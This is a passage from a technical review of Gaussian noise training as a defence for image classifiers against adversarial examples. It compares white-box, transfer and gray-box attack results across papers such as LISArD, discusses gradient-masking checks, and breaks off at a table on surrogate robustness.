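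Noise-trained targets should resist an attack from an ordinary surrogate better than ordinary targets do if the change in gradient direction matters more, and worse if smoothness matters more. If gradient direction matters more, much of the protection should also disappear when the attacker trains the surrogate on similar noise.

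## What have experiments with plain noise augmentation found?

Classifiers trained on noise generally resist attacks made using an ordinary surrogate better than undefended classifiers, which fits the prediction based on gradient direction. They are much less resistant when the attacker has their weights. In the main experiments below, researchers added noise only during training, so the finished classifier always gives the same answer for the same image.

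### Noise with a bounded activation function

Zantedeschi and colleagues combined Gaussian augmentation with a bounded version of ReLU, the usual activation function. ReLU replaces negative signals with zero and passes positive ones on unchanged. The bounded version also reduces every signal above 1 to 1. They reasoned that a small change to an image can grow as it passes through the network's layers, and that capping the signals limits this growth.

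The experiments tested the defence on MNIST with σ = 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.05, using ten noisy copies of each training image. The target was a small convolutional network. The white-box attack was FGSM, sometimes after a random first step. The transfer attacks used an undefended surrogate network with a different architecture.

Noise training contributed most of the benefit. In one white-box test, Zantedeschi and colleagues enlarged the FGSM perturbation until the predicted label changed. The average perturbation needed was 20% of the image's norm for the undefended network, 44% after noise training, and 47% with both noise training and the bounded activation. Without noise training, the bounded activation had mixed results. Against white-box FGSM on MNIST with a budget of 0.1, it raised the small network's accuracy from 73.9% to 87.7% but lowered the other architecture's from 61.9%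 to 58.5%.

Under transferred FGSM attacks with the same budget, noise training raised accuracy from 94.5% to 98.5% on MNIST and from 51.6% to 60.0% on CIFAR-10. Adding the bounded activation reduced these accuracies to 98.1% and 55.7%. It also lowered accuracy in the other four CIFAR-10 transfer tests.

In three of those tests, the undefended network did slightly better than either version of the defence. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, for example, its accuracy was 77.8%, against 76.6% with noise training. The three attacks are designed to find small changes that only just fool the surrogate. Such changes often have little effect on another network, so these tests provide little evidence about how well the defence works.

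The white-box tests were also weak by current standards. FGSM takes only one gradient step, and a larger budget doesn't make up for this, even at 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. Zantedeschi and colleagues did not run PGD. Their comparison with adversarial training used networks trained on FGSM examples, which may not resist PGD at all. They also did not try a surrogate trained on noise.

### Noise that the network learns

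Panda and Roy (2018), in *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed Noise-based Prior Learning (NoL), which multiplies each training image by a noise template of the same size. The 64 templates, one for each position in a batch, start as random values between 0.8 and 1. After each batch, gradient descent adjusts both the network's weights and the templates to lower the loss. Adversarial training instead chooses perturbations that raise the loss.

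The finished classifier multiplies every image by the average template. On CIFAR-10, this template had become a pattern of coloured blobs on a dark background, so it worked more like a fixed mask than random noise. Panda and Roy also tried adding the learned noise instead of multiplying by it, which is closer to Gaussian augmentation, but clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 78.1%.

With multiplicative noise, NoL looked very strong against transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 28% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, with a different network, it raised accuracy from 40.5% to 62.3%.

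The white-box results were much less convincing. Under seven-step PGD, the CIFAR-10 network kept 39.1% accuracy, compared with 2.1% for an undefended one. Panda and Roy give no figure for 20 steps. A missing figure in their tables mostly means accuracy below 5%, so the 13 extra steps apparently removed nearly all the protection. CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern, with 19% accuracy after seven steps and no figure for 20.

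They also report 23% accuracy under seven-step PGD at a budget of 32/255. But each step was 2/255, so the attack could move a colour value by at most 14/255 from its starting point and could not search the whole permitted range.

Panda and Roy acknowledge that NoL alone is not a strong defence and recommend combining it with adversarial training. Adding NoL to adversarial training raised accuracy under 20-step white-box PGD at 8/255 only from 57.3% to 59.2%.

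### Noise alone as a baseline

Later papers often include noise training as a simple baseline for another method. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) report the most informative results in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*. They trained MNIST networks at four noise levels and attacked each one with white-box PGD and with PGD examples transferred from an ordinarily trained network.

*A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust Against Diverse Image Corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) mainly studies blur, bad weather and other common image corruptions. It also tests a noise-trained ImageNet ResNet-50 against two white-box gradient attacks, PGD and DDN.

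The table gives accuracy under attack. For the white-box MNIST rows, Shafahi and colleagues ran PGD with two loss functions, and the table shows the lower accuracy.

| Attacker | Test set | Training noise | Attack and budget | Undefended | Noise-trained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | MNIST | σ = 0.3 | 40-step PGD, L∞ 0.3 | not given | 1.1% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| White-box | MNIST | σ = 0.5 | 40-step PGD, L∞ 0.3 | not given | 11.8% | Shafahi and colleagues |
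| White-box | MNIST | σ = 0.7 | 40-step PGD, L∞ 0.3 | not given | 13.7% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| White-box | MNIST | σ = 1.0 | 40-step PGD, L∞ 0.3 | not given | 1.9% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| White-box | ImageNet | σ = 0.5 | gradient attack, L∞ 0.001 | 18.1% | 28.1% | Rusak and colleagues |
| White-box | ImageNet | σ = 0.5 | gradient attack, L2 0.12 | 41.1% | 49.0% | Rusak and colleagues |
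| White-box | CIFAR-10 | learned | 7-step PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 2.1% | 39.1% | Panda and Roy |
| White-box | CIFAR-10 | learned | 20-step PGD, L∞ 8/255 | no figure | no figure | Panda and Roy |
| Transfer | MNIST | σ = 0.3 | FGSM, L∞ 0.1 | 94.5% | 98.5% | Zantedeschi and colleagues |
| Transfer | CIFAR-10 | σ = 0.05 | FGSM, L∞ 0.1 | 51.6% | 60.0% | Zantedeschi and colleagues |
| Transfer | MNIST | σ = 0.3 | PGD, L∞ 0.3 | not given | 80.7% | Shafahi and colleagues |
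| Transfer | MNIST | σ = 0.5 | PGD, L∞ 0.3 | not given | 89.7% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Transfer | MNIST | σ = 0.7 | PGD, L∞ 0.3 | not given | 89.1% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Transfer | MNIST | σ = 1.0 | PGD, L∞ 0.3 | not given | 83.1% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Transfer | CIFAR-10 | learned | 20-step PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 28% | 80% | Panda and Roy |

The network trained at σ = 0.5 kept 89.7% accuracy against adversarial examples made on an ordinary surrogate network, but only 11.8% in the white-box test, where the attacker had its weights. It was still vulnerable to adversarial examples, but attacks that used the surrogate's gradients mostly missed them. An adversarially trained network kept 93.2% accuracy in the white-box test and 96.8% under transferred PGD.

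The ImageNet gains of eight to ten points came at very small budgets. An L∞ budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the attacked picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would round every value back to the original. It is roughly a sixteenth of the 4/255 that RobustBench uses. At this budget, an adversarially trained network did much better, with 58.5% accuracy. Noise training helped more against random noise, raising the median length of Gaussian noise needed to cause a mistake from 39.0 to 74.8.

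None of these papers reports a white-box PGD result for plain Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most common test. The closest evidence is from Ford and colleagues, who used PGD to search for the nearest error and found that noise training moved it farther away, though less than adversarial training did.

AutoAttack results are also missing. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested Gaussian augmentation against AutoPGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD in AutoAttack, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. But the experiment also added noise during evaluation, so its results do not isolate the effect of training on noise.

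### How gradient masking can make noise training look strong

Some of the highest robustness figures for noise-trained networks come from combining noise with a method that discourages confident predictions. One such method, label smoothing, changes the network's target probabilities. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.2, the target for the correct label falls from 1 to 0.82, and the target for each other label rises from 0 to 0.02. Another method, logit squeezing from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), penalises large scores.

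In MNIST tests by Shafahi and colleagues, combining these methods with noise greatly improved accuracy under 40-step white-box PGD. Accuracy was 0% with label smoothing alone, about 12% with noise alone, and 77% with both. Logit squeezing with noise reached 72% to 79% at its better settings.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) had already tested a very similar combination of logit squeezing and noise at σ = 0.5, also on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. Accuracy was 70.6% under the usual 40-step PGD attack. It fell to 39.0% with 200 larger steps and to 5.0% with 10,000 random starting points per image. Under the same attacks, an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 88.0%.

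Plots of the loss around individual images showed many separate peaks. PGD climbs towards higher loss, so it can get stuck on a low peak while a higher one nearby contains an adversarial example. For some images, only a few starting points led the classifier to make a mistake.

On CIFAR-10, a stronger attack reversed the ranking of two defences. At a budget of 16/255, logit squeezing with noise had 27.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and adversarial training had 16.0%. With 400 steps and 100 starting points, their accuracies fell to 1.7% and 6.7%, respectively.

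These results show gradient masking in the combined methods but do not establish that noise alone causes it. Label smoothing can mask gradients without any noise. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes an adversarially trained network in which label smoothing was used deliberately to mask gradients, making the network look more robust to PGD. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that larger steps, restarts and different starting points could overcome the apparent protection from smoothing.

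### Checks that expose masking

The simplest way to check a reported accuracy is to run the attack for longer. If accuracy is still falling when the attack stops, the reported figure is too high. Shafahi and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 network trained with logit squeezing and noise. Accuracy at 8/255 fell from 49.7% after 20 steps to 42.4% after 100 and 40.9% after 1,000, so it had nearly levelled off. Nine restarts of a shorter attack lowered accuracy by only another two or three points. Shafahi and colleagues did not combine long runs with many restarts or search over step sizes, as Mosbach and colleagues recommend.

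Changing the attack's loss function can have a larger effect. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained with heavy label smoothing and noise with σ of about 0.16, kept 46.8% accuracy when PGD used the cross-entropy loss, but only 19.3% when it used a loss based on differences between scores.

Evaluators can also raise the budget until the attack has to succeed. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so a classifier that still does better than guessing has not faced a working attack. The network with logit squeezing passed this check, with an accuracy of 2.1% at 100/255 and zero at 255/255. However, passing shows only that the attack did not fail completely, and the same network had lost nearly nine percentage points of accuracy when PGD ran for longer.

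Gradient-free attacks avoid some kinds of masking because they use only the classifier's outputs. Mosbach and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates a direction of attack by comparing the loss at random nearby points. It left the MNIST network with logit squeezing at 54.1% accuracy, compared with 70.6% under the usual PGD, so the usual PGD had overstated the network's robustness. SPSA was still much weaker than PGD with many restarts, which left 5.0% accuracy, because a search that doesn't use gradients can also get stuck on a loss surface with many peaks. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that logit squeezing can still slightly improve resistance to gradient-free attacks, so masking may not explain all of its benefit.

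The last check compares white-box attacks with transfer attacks. If the transferred images cause more mistakes, the white-box attack is not working properly. One CIFAR-10 network from Shafahi and colleagues, trained with label smoothing and noise of σ about 0.12, fails this check. It kept 33% accuracy under 20-step white-box PGD but only 10% under transferred attacks. White-box FGSM, which should be weaker than PGD, reduced accuracy to 2%. Accuracy of almost exactly 10% under every transferred attack could also point to a fault in the evaluation, but either way the 33% is not a reliable measure of robustness.

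Transferred examples fool the MNIST networks trained only on noise far less often than white-box PGD does, so these networks pass the test easily. Shafahi and colleagues report the long runs and repeated restarts only for the CIFAR-10 network, so a stronger attack could reduce the MNIST networks' white-box accuracy below 12%.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured this downside directly, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They chose the noise level σ separately for each setting, based on the network's accuracy on damaged pictures.

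On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 95.1% clean accuracy. Adding noise with σ = 0.05 to every training image lowered this to 92.5%, while adding stronger noise (σ = 0.1) to half the images in each batch gave 93.2%. These losses of about two to three points are smaller than the average loss of about eight points that Bunzel found for adversarial training at 8/255.

On ImageNet-100, clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.8% when half of the images were noisy. It was 86.4% when all the images were noisy, but only because the chosen noise was almost invisible (σ = 0.001).

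Kireev and colleagues traced part of the problem to what they call σ-overfitting. The CIFAR-10 network trained only at σ = 0.05 had a lower loss on test images with almost that much noise than on cleaner or noisier ones. This also matters for attacks, because an image attacked with a budget of 8/255 is closer to the original than nearly all the noisy training examples are. Mixing clean images into the training data reduced the overfitting but did not remove it on ImageNet-100.

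The drop in clean accuracy also depends on whether training starts from pretrained or random weights. Rusak and colleagues took an ImageNet network already trained on clean images and fine-tuned it with noise. Even with σ = 0.5, its clean accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. Training from random weights with noise gave worse results.

Clean accuracy usually falls as the training noise gets stronger. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained with mild label smoothing, it was 92.9% at σ of about 0.08, 91.1% at 0.12 and 88.0% at 0.16. MNIST digits are much easier to recognise through noise, and accuracy on them fell only from 99.4% at σ = 0.3 to 98.2% at σ = 1.0.

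## How well does noise training hold up in a direct gray-box test?

Zantedeschi and colleagues attacked their noise-trained networks with adversarial examples made on surrogates with a different architecture. In *LISArD*, Costa, Roxo and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker both the target's architecture and its training set, so only the weights were hidden. Their defence, Learning Image Similarity Adversarial Defense (LISArD), uses Gaussian augmentation and also trains the network to represent a clean image and its noisy copy in the same way. A ResNet-18 trained like this on CIFAR-10 kept 83.54% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 when the PGD examples came from another ResNet-18. When PGD used the network's own weights, accuracy fell to 13.92%.

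### The noisy copy

For every batch of clean images x_C, LISArD makes a second batch x_R:

x_R = x_C + √μ · x_N

Here x_N is Gaussian noise with the same dimensions as the image. If x_N has a standard deviation of 1, then μ is the variance of the added noise and √μ is its standard deviation. Costa and colleagues instead describe μ as the maximum amount of perturbation, meant to imitate an attacker's budget ε, but Gaussian noise has no maximum.

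If μ is the variance and equals 8/255, σ would be √0.0314, or about 0.18, and the noise on a CIFAR-10 image would have a length of about 9.8. If μ is the standard deviation, the same value would give a length of 1.74. These two readings describe quite different training, since Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks made far more errors at σ = 0.15 than at 0.025. Costa and colleagues do not state the value of μ, and in a revised abstract of *LISArD* they specify random Gaussian noise but not its level, so their results are hard to compare with those of other noise experiments.

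### Matching the embeddings

An embedding is the list of numbers that a network computes for an image just before its final layer turns them into class scores. In a ResNet-18 it has 512 entries, and each measures how strongly one learned feature is present. LISArD compares feature i of the clean images with feature j of their noisy copies across the whole batch:

M_ij = Σ_b z_{b,i} z′_{b,j} / ( √(Σ_b z_{b,i}²) · √(Σ_b z′_{b,j}²) )

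Here z_{b,i} is feature i of the b-th clean image, z′_{b,j} is feature j of that image's noisy copy, and M is the cross-correlation matrix. Each entry of M is a cosine, which equals 1 if the two features rise and fall in exact proportion across the batch.

If feature 1 has the values 2 and 1 on the two clean images in a batch, and 1 and 2 on their noisy versions, then M₁₁ = (2·1 + 1·2) / (√5 · √5) = 0.8. The entry would be 1 if the noisy values were 2 and 1, or 4 and 2, because the formula cancels the overall scale. The noise can therefore strengthen or weaken a feature without penalty, as long as it scales the feature's values by the same factor on every image.

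The similarity loss pulls M towards a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

L_S = Σᵢ (1 − M_ii)² + λ Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} M_ij²

In the example, the diagonal entry of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the loss. The first sum makes each feature respond similarly to an image and its noisy copy. The second sum, weighted by a constant λ, makes different features carry different information. Costa and colleagues took this design from Barlow Twins, a method for training networks without labels. There, the second sum stops a network from filling its embedding with copies of one feature.

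### Three losses and their weights

The other two losses are ordinary cross-entropy, L_C on the clean images and L_R on the noisy copies, both with the correct labels. The full training loss is

L = α (L_C + L_R) + (1 − α) L_S / τ

α = 0.5 + (e − 1)/400

where e is the number of the current pass over the data and τ is a constant called the temperature. The weight α is 0.5 on the first pass, about 0.75 halfway through, and 0.9975 on the 200th and last, when the similarity loss has almost no influence.

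Costa and colleagues wanted the network to learn that the two images show the same object before concentrating on classifying it. Whether the similarity loss dominates early training depends on its size relative to the other losses and on λ and τ, whose values they don't report.

Without L_S, the method would be plain Gaussian augmentation on batches that are half clean and half noisy, much like one of the mixtures that Kireev and colleagues tested. The trained classifier is an ordinary ResNet-18 with no extra parameters, and no noise is added to its inputs at test time.

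### Results for ResNet-18

The idea of a gray-box attack based on the target's architecture and data is older than the test by Costa and colleagues, although they call it the first framework based solely on this information. *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (2019) already defines a gray-box attacker as someone who has no direct access to the model but has partial information about how it was built, such as its training data. Taran and colleagues had also assumed that the architecture and data were known.

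The attacker trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and uses it to make adversarial test images with FGSM, ten-step PGD or AutoAttack. Other ResNet-18 networks then classify those images. For LISArD, Costa and colleagues also ran the attacks directly on the defended network.

| Training of the target | Attacker | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from scratch | gray-box | 87.88% | 53.53% | 43.34% | 46.56% |
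| Ordinary, pretrained on ImageNet | gray-box | 94.43% | 38.21% | 3.25% | 7.13% |
| LISArD | gray-box | 87.22% | 83.14% | 83.54% | 84.19% |
| LISArD | white-box | 87.22% | 27.47% | 13.92% | 11.84% |

Transferred attacks lower LISArD's accuracy by three or four percentage points, while AutoAttack lowers it by 75 points when given the model's weights. Most images therefore still have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, but the ordinary surrogate's gradients rarely lead to it.

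The white-box figures look sound. PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM, AutoAttack lowers it slightly more than PGD, and all three lower it far more than the transferred images do, so there is no obvious sign of gradient masking. The figures also partly fill a gap in the earlier work on noise training, which has no AutoAttack result on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network typically keeps almost no accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget, so 11.84% is a small improvement, but it doesn't justify Costa and colleagues' description of LISArD as robust against white-box attacks.

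They also compared the embeddings of clean and attacked images, measuring the distance between the two distributions relative to their spread. The distance was close to zero for LISArD. This agrees with the gray-box accuracies, since a classifier will usually give an image the same label if its embedding hardly changes.

### Other architectures and datasets

The gray-box result was similar for six other architectures on CIFAR-10. In each case the attacker used a surrogate of the target's own architecture.

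| Architecture | Clean, ordinary | Clean, LISArD | Gray-box PGD, ordinary | Gray-box PGD, LISArD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.65% | 88.07% | 0.43% | 84.95% |
| ResNet-101 | 96.25% | 87.64% | 6.60% | 85.03% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.07% | 85.23% | 0.73% | 82.14% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 89.52% | 88.43% | 4.11% | 80.81% |
| VGG-19 | 91.61% | 85.87% | 0.08% | 81.27% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 84.99% | 77.67% | 5.49% | 73.53% |

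Wide ResNet lost the most accuracy to the transferred attack, at 7.6 points, and ResNet-101 the least, at 2.6. The loss in clean accuracy from noise training varied much more, from zero on MobileNetV2 to more than eight points on the two larger ResNets.

The loss of clean accuracy was larger still on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with 100,000 training images. At a budget of 4/255, LISArD raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under transferred PGD from 3.39% to 48.52%, but its clean accuracy fell from 67.84% to 54.64%. On CIFAR-100, at a budget of 8/255, the defended ResNet-18 had 59.47% clean accuracy and 55.72% accuracy under transferred PGD. When the attacker knew the defended model's weights, PGD reduced its accuracy to 6.70%.

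Costa and colleagues give no white-box results for Tiny ImageNet or for the six other architectures. They note that some of the images LISArD still got wrong show objects that blend into the background, which are hard to classify even without an attack.

### Comparison with adversarial distillation

The rival defences all use adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns from the outputs of another network, the teacher, while training on adversarial examples. AdaAD also uses the teacher to help find those examples. PeerAiD trains a second network alongside the student, on adversarial examples made against the student.

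The strongest of the three, DGAD, comes from *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (2024). A teacher that mislabels a clean image can pass the mistake on to the student. DGAD therefore adjusts each image's weight based on whether the teacher labels the clean version correctly, and makes adversarial examples only from images the teacher gets right.

The accuracies below are for AutoAttack, and the times are for one pass over CIFAR-10.

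| Method | CIFAR-10, gray-box | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-100, gray-box | CIFAR-100, white-box | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaAD | 78.14% | 51.37% | 59.55% | 26.74% | 9 min 52 s |
| PeerAiD | 82.63% | 52.57% | 57.80% | 27.33% | 2 min 13 s |
| DGAD | 85.83% | 52.34% | 61.33% | 27.66% | 9 min 54 s |
| LISArD | 84.19% | 11.84% | 56.91% | 5.71% | 25 s |
| LISArD with adversarial training | 78.54% | 46.11% | 52.52% | 21.13% | 1 min 37 s |

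In Costa and colleagues' gray-box tests, DGAD beat LISArD on CIFAR-10 under all three attacks, by 1.6 to 1.9 points, and all three rivals beat LISArD on CIFAR-100. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that LISArD performs best in gray-box settings. Against an attacker who had the model's weights, DGAD's lead on CIFAR-10 was about 40 points.

LISArD's advantage is that it trains quickly. A pass with DGAD took about 24 times as long. At that rate, 200 passes would take 33 hours, compared with the 1 hour 27 minutes that Costa and colleagues measured for LISArD. They also say that LISArD takes no longer than ordinary training, but they report no time for ordinary training, and each LISArD step puts two batches through the network instead of one.

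The table also mixes results from two sets of networks. Costa and colleagues trained the three rivals themselves for the gray-box test, using the published code, but copied the white-box results from the original papers. DGAD's clean accuracy was 87.50% for the network they trained and 85.75% for the one in the original paper.

LISArD performs best when adversarial examples are removed from every method's training, and Costa and colleagues emphasize this comparison. But two of the rivals then do badly even on clean CIFAR-10 images, where PeerAiD's accuracy fell to 10.00%, the same as guessing, and DGAD's fell to 41.19%. Oddly, DGAD's time per pass fell by only six seconds, so the removed step can't account for much of that time.

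AdaAD still had 88.89% clean accuracy after the change. Its accuracy was 67.06% under transferred AutoAttack and 0.11% under white-box AutoAttack. A network trained without noise can therefore do fairly well in this gray-box test and have practically no robustness once an attacker has its weights.

When Costa and colleagues added adversarial training to LISArD, gray-box accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 5.65 points. They suggest that adversarial examples weaken the network's ability to generalise. The adversarially trained version was already 6.80 points less accurate on clean images, and the transferred attack lowered its accuracy by only 1.9 points, compared with 3.0 for the original.

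### How much of the protection comes from noise?

Costa and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with parts of the loss missing. The first row below is the ordinary network trained from scratch.

| Losses used | Clean | Gray-box PGD | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_C only | 87.88% | 43.34% | 44.5 |
| L_C and L_S | 85.96% | 61.96% | 24.0 |
| L_R and L_S | 84.00% | 81.42% | 2.6 |
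| L_C, L_R and L_S | 87.22% | 83.54% | 3.7 |

No row has L_C and L_R without L_S, which would be plain Gaussian augmentation. That comparison matters because the other rows suggest that most of the protection comes from learning to classify noisy images. In the second row, the network sees noisy images only through the similarity loss, and its accuracy still drops 24 points under attack. When it also has to classify the noisy copies, the drop is between two and four points. The similarity loss may well help, since the second row is 18.6 points better than the first under attack, but these results don't show how much it adds to a network that already learns to label noisy images.

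A second set of ablations tested α and τ. With neither, the network had 68.61% clean accuracy and 66.48% under transferred PGD. Adding α alone gave 75.01% and 72.26%, and adding τ alone gave 84.14% and 80.87%. Costa and colleagues take the effect of α as a sign that image similarity matters, but the figures fit the opposite reading at least as well, because α phases out the similarity loss as training goes on. Accuracy under attack rose together with clean accuracy, and the gap between them widened slightly, from 2.1 points with neither α nor τ to 3.7 with both. The two therefore seem to have made the network a better classifier in general without making the attack less effective.

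They also tried replacing the Gaussian noise with adversarial perturbations. Accuracy under transferred PGD was then 12.80% with FGSM images, 17.58% with PGD images and 36.21% with AutoAttack images, all worse than the undefended network trained from scratch. LISArD with adversarial training reached 78.48% under the same attack, so these results don't show that noise beats adversarial training. The version with PGD images took 2 hours 11 minutes to train in total, whereas 200 passes of the adversarially trained version would take more than five hours. The faster version probably reused a fixed set of adversarial images instead of making new ones against the network as it changed, which may explain its lower accuracy.

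### Pretraining, learning rate and batch size

Under transferred PGD, the two undefended ResNet-18 networks differed by 40 points (43.34% and 3.25%), and the only stated difference between them is pretraining on ImageNet. The choice of surrogate may explain this gap. Costa and colleagues say they made the adversarial images on the ordinary models with the best clean accuracy, which for ResNet-18 would be a pretrained one. A pretrained target would then share its starting weights with the surrogate and have similar gradients, which would make it more vulnerable to the transferred images than a target trained from scratch.

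LISArD's clean accuracy of 87.22% is close to that of the network trained from scratch and far below that of the pretrained one, so LISArD probably started from random weights too. If so, the fair baseline is the network trained from scratch, which scored 43.34% under attack. The defence gained 40 points over that network, compared with 80 over the pretrained one.

The same problem probably affects some of the other architectures. Costa and colleagues label the ordinary ResNet-50 as trained from scratch, but it reached 96.65% clean accuracy, more than the pretrained ResNet-18. They used a learning rate of 0.001 throughout, and Zimmer and Karame got only 89% from a ResNet-18 trained from scratch at that rate. The ordinary ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 were therefore probably pretrained, and their accuracies of 0.43% and 6.60% under transferred PGD may be due more to shared starting weights than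 to the lack of a defence.

LISArD's learning rate and batch size are a further concern, because low learning rates and large batches both made networks more resistant to transfer attacks in Zimmer and Karame's tests. LISArD used a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 2,048. When Zimmer and Karame kept the learning rate at 0.1, they saw no improvement until the batch size reached 2,048, where accuracy under transfer attacks rose to 26%, averaged over single networks and ensembles trained on the full dataset. At that batch size, one pass over CIFAR-10 contains only about 25 weight updates, compared with 391 at the common size of 128.

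These settings are unlikely to explain the whole result. In Zimmer and Karame's tests, the low learning rate also made the targets different from the surrogates, but Costa and colleagues apparently trained both at the same low rate. In their test, an ordinary MobileNetV2 kept only 0.73% accuracy and an ordinary Wide ResNet 4.11%, and both had clean accuracies low enough to suggest training from scratch. A low learning rate alone evidently gave these two networks no protection. The batch size is harder to rule out, because Costa and colleagues state it only for LISArD.

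A clean comparison would train two ResNet-18 networks from the same random weights, with the same learning rate and batch size, one on L_C alone and the other on L_C and L_R. Training a third network with L_S added would show what the similarity loss contributes.

### Attacks that were not built for transfer

FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack all look for a mistake by the network they are run on, and nothing in them favours mistakes that other networks share. In Costa and colleagues' gray-box test of defended CIFAR-10 networks, transferred FGSM did the most damage to LISArD and all three rivals, and transferred AutoAttack did the least. This is the reverse of the order Costa and colleagues describe when they argue that the test is demanding because the attacks rank as they do in the white-box test, with AutoAttack the strongest. The pattern looks like the overfitting to the surrogate that Wang and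 colleagues described.

Attacks designed for transfer can fool other networks far more often than PGD does. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three ordinary networks of other architectures 6.2% of the time on average, at a budget of 16/255. Examples from the transfer attack OPS, made on the same ResNet-50, fooled them 71.9% of the time. At 4/255, the averages were 2.8% for PGD and 14.3% for OPS.

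A better attack may still not be enough against a defended target. The same researchers used an ordinary ResNet-50 to craft attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 4/255, using only images that the models had classified correctly. PGD succeeded 0.4% of the time and OPS 2.2%, compared with 32.2% for PGD using the target's own weights. The two models had the same architecture and the attack was strong, but the surrogate had learned to rely on different features.

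LISArD may resist OPS from an ordinary surrogate for the same reason. An attacker would naturally respond by changing how the surrogate is trained. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that a defended surrogate can greatly improve transfer to defended targets, although two of the paper's attacks did better on ImageNet with an undefended one. Costa and colleagues used only ordinarily trained surrogates, so their attacker knew the architecture and the images but did not exploit the target's noise training.

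## What if the attacker's own model is trained on noise too?

An attacker who knows about the target's noise training can add the same kind of noise when training the surrogate. This produces a matched surrogate, which is trained the same way as the target and differs from the target only through chance, such as the random starting weights and the particular noise drawn.

Defenders should expect attackers to train their own models on noise. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* points out that a company may keep its defended model private, but the defence strategy is often public, and other people may have released models that use it. Noise training leaves especially little to hide, just the type of noise and the value of σ. An attacker who doesn't know σ can train one surrogate at each of several noise levels, and each takes about as much compute to train as an ordinary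 network.

Noise training may protect a target mainly by turning its gradient away from that of an ordinary surrogate. If so, an attacker who trains the surrogate on noise too should regain much of the attack's lost success, because the same training may turn the surrogate's gradient the same way. Any protection that comes from moving the inputs the target misclassifies farther from the original image would remain.

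### Early substitutes trained on noisy images

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, used noisy images to attack defences that hide or distort gradients. Their attacker has neither the weights nor the training data, and need not know that there is a defence, but can send images to the target and read its raw scores. The attack has four steps:

1. Copy the images to be attacked several times, adding random noise of a different strength to each copy.
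2. Send the noisy copies to the target and record its scores.
3. Train a substitute to reproduce those scores.
4. Run a gradient attack on the substitute, checking along the way whether the current image fools the target.

Training on noise helps the substitute learn how the target's scores change around each image. In a test on an undefended MNIST network, adversarial examples from a substitute trained this way needed an average L2 change of 1.57, compared with 3.10 for a substitute trained without noise and 1.25 for a white-box attack.

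One of the defences, random feature nullification, deletes random pixels during both training and use, so the models it protects also learn from a kind of noisy image. Its inventors reported that it resisted 71% of adversarial examples when each pixel could change by up to 0.25. With the same limit, Hashemi and colleagues fooled it on 94 of 100 MNIST digits. They also fooled thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, on all 100 CIFAR-10 images they tried. However, the average L2 change to those images was 2.79, well above the 1.74 that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

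These were not strictly transfer attacks. To train the substitute for random feature nullification, the attacker had to send 70,000 noisy images to the target, and the last step needed further queries. Few of the systems in Grosse and colleagues' survey would allow this.

In one experiment, Hashemi and colleagues trained a substitute model without any queries, using MNIST digits with uniform rather than Gaussian noise added and their ordinary labels. They used it to attack Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. The attack succeeded on all 100 digits, with an average L2 change of 3.23, but it still checked candidate images against the defended model. Defense-GAN does not train its classifier on Gaussian noise, so the experiment doesn't test the case where both models are trained on noise.

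### The "little robustness" effect

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) studied how a surrogate's own defensive training affects transfer, using ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in their adversarial training budget. They chose 1,000 ImageNet images, gave each a random wrong label as the target, and ran a 300-step attack with momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients, under an L∞ limit of 16/255.

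The table shows how often the target gave the chosen label. ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with written descriptions.

| Surrogate's training budget (L2) | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 V2 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
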